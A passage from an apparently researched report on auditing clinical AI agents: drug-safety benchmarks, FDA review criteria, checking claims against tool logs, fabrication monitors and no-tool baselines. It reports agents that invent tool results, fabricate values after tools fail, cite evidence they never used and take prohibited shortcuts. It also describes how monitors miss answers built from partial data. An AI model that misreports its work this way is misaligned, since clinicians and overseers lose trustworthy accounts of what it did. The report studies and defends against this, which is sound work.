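| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 33.3% | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
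| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% | 33.3% | 54.9% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Mean of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

The "rule applies" and "rule doesn't apply" columns cover subsets of the changed-fact questions. Most models were better at giving a warning than at dropping one. MedGemma is Gemma with extra medical training, which raised its scores in every column but left a wide gap between the "rule applies" and "rule doesn't apply" scores. Llama-3.1-8B, TxAgent's base model, solved five pairs.

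Part of the gap may come from the format. When a rule doesn't apply, the right option is often "None of the above", and models may choose it too rarely. An unneeded warning is also usually less dangerous than a missed one, although it can leave a patient in pain or without a suitable drug. But the models also got about 42% of the questions wrong when the rule did apply.

Pregnancy questions were the easiest, with a mean accuracy of 84.5%, probably because pregnancy is a familiar reason to avoid a drug. Accuracy was only 30.0% for rules that depend on the patient having a particular disease or condition.

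Hou and colleagues argue that the models notice the changed fact but don't base their answers on it. Among wrong answers to questions where the rule no longer applied, 85.6% mentioned the changed fact and 69.8% kept the same choice of drug. The models had therefore read the fact, but they may not have known the threshold, because the questions didn't state the rule and the models had no tools to look it up. An agent with the label in its context might do much better if it used the label. The scores are best read as an estimate of how an agent answers from memory when it doesn't use the label.

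A pediatric case from Gao and colleagues shows the opposite error, a missed warning. DeepSeek-R1, working without tools, judged a corticosteroid safe for a child. ATHENA-R1 retrieved the drug's label and found that it can suppress the HPA axis, the hormone system that controls the body's cortisol production. Doctors knew about this risk long before DeepSeek-R1 was trained, so outdated knowledge is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the model had the fact in memory and failed to apply it to this patient. However, ATHENA-R1's developers chose this single example, so we can't infer from it how common such errors are.

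### How a list of tool calls affects trust

ATHENA-R1 presents each recommendation with a trace, a step-by-step account of what it looked up and how it reasoned. Gao and colleagues asked experts from 28 rare disease organizations to compare its answers with those of other models, mostly Qwen3-8B, its base model. The group included clinicians, researchers and patient advocates. The experts saw two answers side by side, each with its reasoning but without the model's name, and 23 of them completed 110 comparisons.

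| Criterion | Preferred ATHENA-R1 |
|---|---|
| Traceability of the reasoning | 95.5% |
| Helpfulness of the rationale | 94.5% |
| Possibility of harm | 61.8% |
| Accuracy of content | 58.2% |

In at least 37 of the 110 comparisons, an evaluator preferred ATHENA-R1 for traceability but not for safety. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.67 for traceability and 3.76 for possibility of harm, its lowest score.

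The evaluators evidently judged the criteria separately to some extent, because if a good trace had simply made everything else look better, the preferences for safety and accuracy should have been closer to 95%. The trace may still have raised the other ratings a little, which the design can't rule out because every answer came with its own trace. Hiding the models' names probably didn't help much, since evaluators could have told which model had tools from its lookups in a drug database.

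Researchers could directly measure how a list of tool calls affects clinicians' acceptance of a wrong recommendation. They could show one group the recommendation with the list and another group the same recommendation without it, then count how many in each group accept it. A third group could see real tool calls whose outputs don't support the recommendation, which is closest to what an agent produces when it calls tools but answers from memory.

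One hospital case in the same paper shows how hard it can be to judge an answer from its trace. A 51-year-old woman with severe asthma had just had a heart attack and needed a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug that can narrow the airways. ATHENA-R1 ruled out propranolol for this reason and suggested metoprolol, bisoprolol or carvedilol. But carvedilol, like propranolol, blocks the receptors that keep the airways open, and its US label lists asthma as a contraindication.

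Three physicians rated this answer on eight criteria. Their averages were 4.75, 4.38 and 2.17 out of 5, and all three gave it at least 4 for task success. The answer cited drug labels but included carvedilol, which is contraindicated for this patient according to its own label. Two physicians still rated the answer highly, and the third's low average may have had nothing to do with carvedilol. The mistake may not have come from memory, because the label text could have been missing or misread.

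### What the FDA wants clinicians to be able to review

In the United States, whether clinicians can check a recommendation also affects how the FDA regulates the software that makes it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

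To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs and sources and explain in plain language how it works and how they validated it. The output should also flag any missing patient data. For software that recommends drugs, the developer should keep the drug information current, prominently display its source, and give users a way to get up-to-date information, such as a link to the drug label.

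Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA is concerned about automation bias in these cases, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems.

The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), criticizes the guidance for mentioning AI only in passing. At a town hall in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software built on language models may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. He also said that the agency has no specific advice on what kind of usability testing would demonstrate this.

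An answer from the model's memory that includes citations can appear to meet this standard while defeating its purpose. A clinician who finds a fitting passage in the cited label will reasonably assume that the recommendation was based on it.

When a recommendation depends on a single fact, it mostly doesn't matter where the agent got that fact, as long as the clinician can verify it. For example, an oncologist who opens the current capecitabine label will see that the test is no longer optional.

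The objection is weaker when the agent chooses between treatments. A model that has already selected a drug can cite the passages that support it and leave out a contraindication or a better alternative. The clinician then reviews evidence that may be cited accurately but played no part in the choice. The FDA recommends that the inputs behind a recommendation "do not omit material information", but a clinician who sees only the citations can't tell what is missing. The agency's recommendations for this criterion also don't include testing whether the advice would change if the cited source changed.

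## Checking the agent's claims against the log of tool calls

A reviewer can use the log to compare each claim in an answer with what the tools returned, and to see what the agent never looked up. This does not require running the agent again, so a hospital can check answers the agent has already given.

### The procedure

The log has to come from software that the model can't write to. Gurram's models reported results for calls that no software had run, so a model's account of its own calls can't serve as the log. A log kept by the tool's server is better than one kept by the harness, because the people who built the agent usually control the harness too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends email. The agent's operator supplies the agent's log, so the independent record is the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.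 A hospital's equivalent would be the access log of its patient record system.

The log should keep each tool output exactly as the model received it. If the harness shortened a drug label before passing it on, the reviewer needs the shortened version. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) links each claim to a quotation from a tool output, its position in that output, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone later edits the text, the hash will no longer match.

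Next, the reviewer splits the answer into individual claims. For example, "Give 5 mg twice daily, since his kidneys are working well" contains a dose and a judgement about the kidneys, and the log may support only one of them. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, fixes the list of claims before the audit begins and requires a result for each, so that the auditor can't skip a difficult claim or merge it with an easier one.

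Claims about doses, interactions, contraindications and patient values need a tool source, as does any advice that may have changed since the model's training. A statement such as "high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke" can come from general knowledge. A pharmacist should write this rule before anyone reads the answers, because it is tempting to reclassify an unsupported claim as general knowledge afterwards.

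The reviewer then looks for an output that fully supports each remaining claim, for the right patient and the right time. Last year's creatinine result doesn't support a claim about today's kidney function. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that ordinary logs record queries, retrieved papers and executed code, but not which evidence supports which claim. A person or a second model therefore has to match each claim to its evidence.

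It helps to score whether a claim is true separately from whether the log supports it, as *AgenticFinBench* does. A true claim that neither appears in the log nor follows from anything in it probably came from the model's memory.

Numbers the agent calculated won't appear in any tool output, so the reviewer has to recompute them from logged inputs. *NumTrace* (2026), which audits financial reports, records whether the agent copied or computed each number. For a computed number, it stores the formula and the location of every input so software can repeat the calculation. The same kind of record would work for a dose per kilogram or a risk score.

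These checks cover only claims the agent made. To find missing evidence, the reviewer needs a list, written in advance, of what this type of question requires. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes the general need as a sufficient record for each claim and a committed set for detecting omissions. A search that correctly returns nothing still counts as looking for the evidence.

### One recommendation, checked

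Suppose an 82-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. His doctor asks an agent what dose of apixaban, an anticoagulant, to prescribe. The agent looks up his age, weight and latest creatinine, reads the dosage section of the label and writes a recommendation with eight claims. The patient and the log are invented, but the dosing rule comes from the US label.

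| Claim | Needs a tool source? | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticoagulants lower the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation. | No | – | Not counted |
| 2. The patient is 82. | Yes | Age 82 | Supported |
| 3. He weighs 71 kg. | Yes | 71 kg, measured today | Supported |
| 4. His creatinine is 1.3 mg/dL. | Yes | 1.3 mg/dL, this morning | Supported |
| 5. His creatinine clearance is 54 mL/min. | Yes | Inputs that give 44 mL/min | Contradicted |
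| 6. The dose is 5 mg twice daily, or 2.5 mg if at least two of these apply: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. | Yes | The same rule, in the label | Supported |
| 7. He meets only one condition, so he should take 5 mg twice daily. | Yes | Follows from claims 2, 3, 4 and 6 | Supported |
| 8. None of his other medicines interacts with apixaban. | Yes | No lookup of his medicines or of interactions | Unsupported |

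The reviewer recomputes the fifth claim with the standard formula for men:

(140 − 82) × 71 / (72 × 1.3) ≈ 44 mL/min

The error doesn't affect this dose, because the label's rule uses creatinine itself, but the doctor might use the wrong clearance to dose another drug.

Citation precision is the share of claims needing a tool source that the outputs support:

5 / 7 ≈ 71%

Coverage is the share of required evidence that the agent looked for. Say the hospital's list for this question has six items: age, weight, creatinine, the label's dosage section, the patient's current medicines and the label's interaction section. The agent looked for four of them, so its coverage is four out of six.

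4 / 6 ≈ 67%

If the agent had left out the claim about interactions, its precision would have risen to 5/6, or 83%, but the patient would have been no safer. The label calls for half the dose of apixaban if he takes ketoconazole, an antifungal that raises apixaban levels. Coverage would have stayed at 67%, so a reviewer should report both precision and coverage.

### CliniCARE-Bench

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check on a large scale to real patient records. Eighteen of the 19 authors list an affiliation with Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation. The finding that accuracy alone is a poor guide suits that business, which is a reason to look closely at how they made the benchmark.

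Clinicians wrote 25 scenarios, each a question that a hospital might ask when reviewing past care. One asks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers applied each scenario to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from one academic medical center, which gave 750 cases. The agent searches the patient's record and a set of policy documents with logged tools, then returns one of four verdicts:

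- Yes
- No
- Indeterminate: Lack of Data, when the record lacks evidence that the question requires
- Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous, when the evidence is there but supports more than one reading

Language models also produced most of the reference verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every case using the scenario's full decision rules, which the tested agents didn't receive. The three agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, where the majority decided. They gave three different verdicts on the other 11, which went to clinicians.

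Clinicians then reviewed a sample of 75 cases. Their verdicts matched the reference in all 46 unanimous cases but in only 18 of 24 split ones (75%). If that rate holds for all 183 split cases, clinicians would dispute about 46 reference verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark. The clinicians worked from the three models' reports and didn't search the records themselves, so they could easily have missed evidence that all three models missed.

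Accuracy across the 16 systems ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Because the labels are uncertain, small differences between systems mean little.

| System | Harness | Accuracy | Accuracy without prohibited shortcuts | Firm verdict when the reference was indeterminate | Citation precision | Required findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 96.4% | 76.3% |
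| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | opencode | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 90.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 66.4% | 56.1% | 52.7% | 96.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | opencode | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 93.0% | 73.2% |

For each scenario, clinicians listed shortcuts that an agent must not take, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone or treating the time a doctor ordered a scan as the time of the scan. When the researchers counted a verdict only if it was correct and the agent had taken none of these shortcuts, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the most, and about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut.

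All 16 systems gave definite verdicts too readily. When the reference verdict was indeterminate, they answered yes or no in 21.3 to 55.3% of cases. They made the opposite error, withholding a verdict that the record supported, in 7.3 to 16.5%. Running the agent again would not reliably expose these mistakes. In a test of five systems on 148 cases, each system gave the same wrong verdict three times in a row on 13.5 to 20.9% of the cases.

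Citation precision had little to do with accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini was nearly ten points less accurate than GPT-5.5 but had the same precision. Precision scores clustered by harness, averaging 96.5% for Codex, 92.2% for opencode, 89.8% for Gemini CLI and 87.7% for Claude Code. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the harness largely determines whether a reader can trace a claim to its evidence, while the model determines whether the verdict is correct.

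This pattern may partly reflect the vendor rather than the harness, because Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each ran only their own company's models. The better evidence comes from opencode, where six unrelated models stayed within about three points of each other. Comparing one model's citation precision across harnesses would have tested the conclusion directly. The researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three harnesses, but they reported its accuracy and process scores there, not its citation precision.

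The harness with the highest precision reported fewer of the required findings than the one with the lowest. Claude Opus 5 reported more of the required findings than the Codex systems did, but it also made more claims that the evidence couldn't support. Across all harnesses, claims that failed the check were three to five times as likely to be unverifiable as contradicted.

### A verdict without the decisive test

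*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a shorter account on Scale AI's website, describes a patient with cirrhosis who came to hospital with hepatic encephalopathy. This is confusion that sets in when a failing liver lets toxins build up, and it usually has a trigger. The question was whether the record established the trigger and whether doctors had checked for the main possible triggers.

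The systems found plausible triggers. The patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, and had abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected, and nobody had sampled it, so the correct verdict under the scenario's rules was Indeterminate: Lack of Data.

Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm verdict, 12 of them "Yes", with stated confidence of up to 100%. Seven asserted that the patient had no infection of the fluid, relying on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests for it. A reviewer could catch this quickly from the log, which contains no fluid result to support the claim.

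The "Yes" verdicts are easier to defend than the claim about infection, since the patient did have known triggers and a clinician might reasonably answer "Yes" to a looser version of the question. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to a sound investigation because only it raised the missing test, but it still answered "No". The three systems with the correct verdict met none of the scenario's five requirements for a sound investigation, so their reports gave readers no good reason to believe them.

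### Two automatic detectors

Nobody can review every answer by hand, so researchers have built checks for particular failures that take less work. For one such check, Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt requiring a line before every answer that shows whether the model's lookup worked, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The instruction lists what counts as failure, including errors, empty results, redacted values, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape.

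This instruction cut dishonest responses to failed tools from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 test items, 92 improved and one got worse. It also helped with the prompts of three existing agent frameworks, though less. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the domains held back for testing.

A harness could also use a simple text search to block any answer that lacks the line or declares a failure. When a model declared FAILED, the response was an honest report in at least 99.7% of cases. When it left the line out, it fabricated a value in 45.8 to 49.1% of cases.

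Every tool output in this benchmark was unusable, so the results don't show how often a model would declare FAILED after a lookup that had worked. A clinical agent that did this often would be safe but not very useful. The line also covers only whether the tool returned a usable value, so an agent can truthfully write OK and then answer from memory.

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks the answer against the tool outputs. Their first version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. They replaced it with a sequence of narrower checks:

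1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the retrieved rows. This happens before the first check can object, so that a correct total doesn't look like an invented number.
4. A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question.

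An objection sends the answer back for one revision, so the agent can keep a correct answer if the objection is mistaken. A language model also monitors the run after any error and can advise the agent on what to do next.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With the code checks but without the language model's final check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

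With partial data, the monitor reduced the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the final check, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor. A shortened table produces no error message, so the monitor did not intervene in 224 of 324 such runs. A total computed from half the rows also passes the recalculation, because the recalculation uses the same half.

A hospital should be careful about copying the first check unchanged. It flags an answer only when none of the main values appears in the outputs, so an answer with a real creatinine and an invented dose would pass. Small numbers also match by accident. For example, a "5" from a potassium result could seem to support a dose of 5 mg. Clinical software would need to match the drug, the unit and the patient as well as the number. When a tool returns only some of the records, the most direct remedy is for it to report how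 many exist, so that code can detect when the agent received ten medicines out of 14.

### Checking citations in medical answers

Researchers began checking citations in medical answers before agents with many tools became common. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose.

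Models often get references wrong when they write them without tools. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) classified 24,518 responses. Only 30.9% gave a real paper with a working identifier, and 55.4% gave a title the researchers couldn't find. Tools mostly solve this problem. In CliniCARE-Bench, at least 98.5% of the record identifiers each system cited came from records it had retrieved.

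Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test, SourceCheckup, which was developed at Stanford. SourceCheckup generates a question from a medical reference text, asks a model to answer it, splits the response into statements and asks a second model whether the cited sources support each one. The team tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*.

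Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their own sources. Even GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of its statements unsupported. The rate for whole responses is higher because a response with one unsupported statement counts as not fully supported.

These models are now old, but *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of 14 newer ones. Each model answered 222 questions from sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

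Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation didn't contain. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication. The quotation supported the aspirin and its dose but didn't mention when to start. A clinician who checked the quotation quickly could assume that it covered the timing too.

The researchers then searched the guideline sections that each model had received for the missing support. Counting what they found raised Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. A reviewer who checks only the cited passage will therefore reject many claims that the log supports. A reviewer who searches the whole log will accept them, even though a clinician can't verify them from the citation. Checking only the cited passage measures how useful the citations are to a reader, while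 searching the whole log comes closer to measuring support as defined here.

An earlier study of a clinical agent had human experts do this check. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 cancer tools, including a database of cancer mutations, a library of guidelines and models that read tissue slides. They tested it on 20 simulated patients, and it made 56 of the 64 required tool calls.

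Four experts assessed the agent's 257 citations. They judged that 194 (75.5%) matched the accompanying statement, 59 (23.0%) were unrelated to it and 4 (1.6%) conflicted with it. They rated 223 of the agent's 245 statements (91.0%) as correct. Since 63 citations failed but only 22 statements did, many of the failed citations probably accompanied correct statements. The agent may have drawn those facts from its training and cited a document that didn't contain them, or it may have taken them from the right document and cited the wrong one.

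### How reliable are model judges?

Most of these studies use a language model to decide whether a source supports a claim, and models agree with people fairly well on that narrow question. In SourceCheckup's first version, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Stanford HAI reports that the model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

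Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 70 cases. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 between the judge and one annotator, 0.81 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two annotators. But both annotators co-authored the paper and presumably shared an understanding of what "fully supported" meant. The judge agreed less with two other models, with kappas of 0.79 and 0.65, so a different judge could produce noticeably different rates.

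Judges do worse on vague questions. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs into types of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or getting stuck in a loop, the models agreed on 67% of runs. When they asked the same models to compare the final answer with a known correct one, agreement rose to 94%.

A judge also needs information about what the tool can do. Sethi and colleagues set aside the questions that the tool couldn't answer. On those questions, the judge had labelled some truthful refusals dishonest. A human annotator checked the ten such labels in the sample and confirmed none of them. A hospital that automates this check should give the judge the tool's description along with its output.

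In CliniCARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 was a judge, one of the models tested and one of the three models used to produce the reference verdicts. It was the only judge of citation precision and the reporting of required findings. When it graded 200 reports twice for required findings, it made the same decision 97.9% of the time. This shows that its grading was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes both times. GPT-5.5 didn't rank its own citations above those of other OpenAI models. It could still favour the way OpenAI's models write reports, which might explain part of Codex's lead. Chatrath and colleagues leave a test with an independent judge to future work.

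The safest approach for a hospital is to have code check identifiers, numbers and whether a call took place, and to use a model only to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Clinicians should then check a sample of the model's judgements, including claims it accepted, because wrongly accepting a dose is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one.

### Supported claims that came from memory

Even a perfect judge would have only the answer and the log to work with. It could establish that nothing in the log supports a claim, but when the log does support a claim, the agent may still have produced it from memory, as in the Cobenfy example.

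When the judge in the guideline study searched for missing support, it found evidence for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims in text that the model had received but hadn't quoted. The model may have drawn on that text, or it may have already known the facts.

CliniCARE-Bench hints that this happens with clinical policies. Chatrath and colleagues removed the policy documents from five systems and reran 148 cases. Two systems became less accurate, two became more accurate and one didn't change, but chance could explain all of the differences. The systems could cite the documents correctly when they had them, yet they reached about as many correct verdicts without them. They may have remembered the policies from training, and some of the rules also appear in the questions. However, 148 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect from removing the documents.

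The apixaban recommendation has the same problem. Five of its claims passed the check, including the dosing rule. That rule has been on the label for years, so any recent model has probably memorized it. To find out whether the agent took the rule from a tool's output or from memory, a reviewer has to run the agent again under different conditions.

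## Taking the tools away or replacing them

The simplest test is to take away the agent's tools. If it still recommends the right dose of apixaban without access to the label, it didn't need the label to answer correctly. Evaluators can also keep the tools but have a language model make up their outputs, or ask about facts too recent for the model to have learned. These tests compare scores across many questions, so they measure how much tools matter on average but can seldom show where a particular answer came from.

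### The no-tool baseline

A no-tool baseline is a model's accuracy on a set of questions when it has no tools. The evaluator subtracts it from the accuracy of the same model on the same questions with tools:

gain from tools = accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools

Published comparisons often change more than the tools. On the multiple-choice version of TreatmentPC, TxAgent scored 86.8%, while its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 56.1% without tools. The 30.7-point gap can't be attributed to the tools alone, because TxAgent also had extra training.

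Gao and colleagues also ran a condition that is closer to a proper baseline. They made TxAgent give its final answer in the first step, before any tool had returned anything, and it scored 73.5%. By that measure, the tools and the extra reasoning steps that come with them added 13.3 points. The other 17.4 points are the gap between two models that both answered without tool outputs, so they probably come from training.

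Even this baseline may be too low. The group removed examples from TxAgent's training data if they answered from general knowledge instead of tool outputs. TxAgent therefore got little training in answering from memory, and its one-step score may understate its knowledge.

Tools can also lower a model's score, as they did for GPT-5 on TreatmentPC. Gao and colleagues compared their newer agent, ATHENA-R1, mainly with other models. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 39.2% on TreatmentPC, but the gap between that and ATHENA-R1's score again reflects the effects of both tools and training.

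A clean comparison also keeps the prompt the same. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026), a benchmark on surgical images, used the same task instruction with and without tools, adding only a neutral note that tools were available. An average over all the tasks would have hidden the mixed effect of tools on the medical model Lingshu-32B, which improved from 0.4 to 10.1 out of 100 at detecting surgical instruments but fell from 2.4 to 0.0 at locating them.

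Evaluators sometimes remove one tool at a time to see which ones matter, but the results are easy to misread because tools overlap. In *AgentHop* (2026), agents answer questions about scientific papers by searching for them and following their citations. GPT-5.3 codex scored 82.5% with all seven tools, 48.6% with none, and 79.3% with only keyword search removed. Without keyword search, the agent could still reach most of the same papers through their citations, so the small drop doesn't show that keyword search is useless.

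Removing one tool can also disable others. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of agents that query databases, points out that a tool may be the agent's only source of information about the system it works on. A clinical agent that loses its patient-record tool can't look up what medicines the patient takes, so it can't use its interaction checker properly either. The drop in accuracy would then reflect the loss of both tools.

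### One hundred questions, asked twice

Suppose a hospital gives its agent the same 100 questions with and without tools. The agent answers 70 correctly without them and 85 with them.

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without tools** | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| **Wrong without tools** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

20 gained − 5 lost = 15 points

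The agent scored 15 points higher with tools, but it got five questions wrong only when it had them. Someone should read the logs for these five first, because the tools may have made the advice worse. Perhaps a tool returned a drug label without the section on older patients, and the agent dropped a correct answer to follow it. You can't work out the number of such questions from the two totals, because the agent would also score 70 and 85 if the tools corrected 15 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 30 and spoiled 15.

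The gain doesn't show whether the 65 answers that were right both times are grounded. With tools, the agent may have taken all 65 from the outputs, or ignored the outputs and answered from memory again. So all 85 of its correct answers could be grounded even if the tools were necessary for only 20 of them (24%). Even those 20 may have come from the extra reasoning steps rather than the data.

GPT-5's results on TreatmentPC show why corrected and spoiled answers should be counted separately. It got about 329 of the 456 cases right without tools and 320 when it had to use them. That net loss of nine could mean that the tools changed almost none of its answers, or that they corrected, say, 60 and spoiled 69. In the first case GPT-5 would be ignoring its tools, and in the second it would be using them, often badly. A developer would fix these two problems differently but couldn't tell from the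 totals which one GPT-5 had.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) made a similar comparison for agents that answer questions about images. Few questions could be solved only with tools. Many tool calls didn't help or only confirmed an answer the model could reach without tools.

Looking only at the questions on which the agent called a tool can mislead, because the agent chooses those questions itself. It may call tools on the ones it finds hard, or on the ones where it can easily think of a search. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), which also tests agents on images, therefore compares accuracy with and without tools separately for the questions on which the agent called a given tool and for the rest. If accuracy rises equally in both groups, that tool alone can't explain the gain. The check works poorly when the agent uses the tool on most questions, because the rest are then few and unusual.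 An agent like ATHENA-R1, which calls tools on every case, leaves no cases without tool calls for comparison.

### Replacing the tools with a language model

Taking tools away changes how the agent works as well as what it knows. Without them, the agent makes no searches, reads no outputs and usually takes fewer steps. The substitution test keeps the searches, the reading and the extra steps, and replaces only the source of the data.

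In Gao and colleagues' version, TxAgent writes its tool calls as usual, but a language model answers them. The model receives the tool's description and the call's arguments, with an instruction to act as the tool and not to answer questions it has no knowledge about. TxAgent receives the reply as if it had come from the real tool.

| Source of the tool outputs | DrugPC | TreatmentPC |
|---|---|---|
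| Real tools | 93.8% | 86.84% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 67.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% | 74.78% |

The TreatmentPC column follows the paper's text, which may have swapped the two models' results. A swap is likely because GPT-4o was the better imitator on DrugPC, and the paper describes the TreatmentPC results as "a similar pattern" in which advanced models improve factual consistency. GPT-4o also did far better than Llama-3.1-8B on TreatmentPC when working on its own (74.1% against 56.1%). The text could still be correct, though. The prompt instructed the imitators to hold back when they lacked knowledge, and GPT-4o may have done so more often, leaving TxAgent with less to work from. In either case, the real tools led by at least 12 points.

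This is good evidence that TxAgent uses its tools, because an agent that ignored every output would score about the same whether the outputs were real or invented. The 21.1-point drop on DrugPC with GPT-4o is about 670 of 3,168 questions, so the content of the outputs must have changed at least roughly that many answers.

The imitated tools also did little or nothing for TxAgent on TreatmentPC. It scored 67.1% and 74.8% with them, compared with 73.5% when it had to answer in one step. So making calls and reading plausible text didn't help much alone, and most of TxAgent's gain on this benchmark probably came from the real data. A related experiment supports this, because TxAgent scored 71.7% with only a tenth of its real tools, no better than in one step.

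The size of the drop depends on the imitator as well as the agent. A model that has memorized the drug labels would return nearly correct text, so the drop would shrink even if the agent still read the outputs carefully. A poor imitator can cause errors that the agent wouldn't have made from memory, which makes the real tools look more valuable than they are. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and a newer imitator would probably produce a smaller drop on the same questions. A hospital that repeats the test should therefore report which model it used and how well that model answers the questions on its own.

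### Questions that memory can't answer

Both tests are easier to interpret if the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. This is why Gao and colleagues built their benchmarks around drugs that the FDA approved in 2024, after the training cutoff of TxAgent's base model.

The protection was only partial from the start. Without tools, Llama-3.1-70B scored 75.1% on the multiple-choice version of DrugPC, where most questions have four options and guessing would score about 25%. New drugs often resemble older ones, so a model that knows how opioids act can answer many questions about a new opioid. Some questions don't require knowledge of a new drug. In one from the TxAgent paper, a 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a past heart attack needs another drug to reduce her cardiovascular risk. The correct answer is ramipril, which doctors have prescribed for more than 30 years.

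Any protection ends when developers train new models on text that includes the 2024 labels. GPT-4o scored 66.3% on the open-ended version of DrugPC in the 2025 paper, and GPT-5 scored 76.9% in the 2026 one. Some of this rise may come from better reasoning or a change in how the researchers scored the answers, but some may come from recall of training data. The training data of 2026 models may also include the benchmark's questions.

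This makes the benchmark a poor way to compare how well 2026 models use tools. Suppose one model learned the 2024 labels in training and scores 88% without tools, while another didn't and scores 70%. Both score 95% with tools. The second model gains 25 points and the first only 7, but they may follow their tools equally well. If the first model stopped using its tools altogether, it would still score 88%, and the drop might look like a small loss of skill even though the model had looked nothing up.

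An evaluator can restore the protection by using facts that postdate the training of every model in the comparison. Published cutoffs are a guide, but a no-tool run is a better check. If a model without tools does much better than guessing, it either knows the answers or can work them out. The evaluator can then drop the questions it answered correctly, but should measure the gain from tools on fresh runs. The model would get some of the remaining questions right by luck on a second try, and a comparison with the original no-tool run would count that luck as a benefit of tools.

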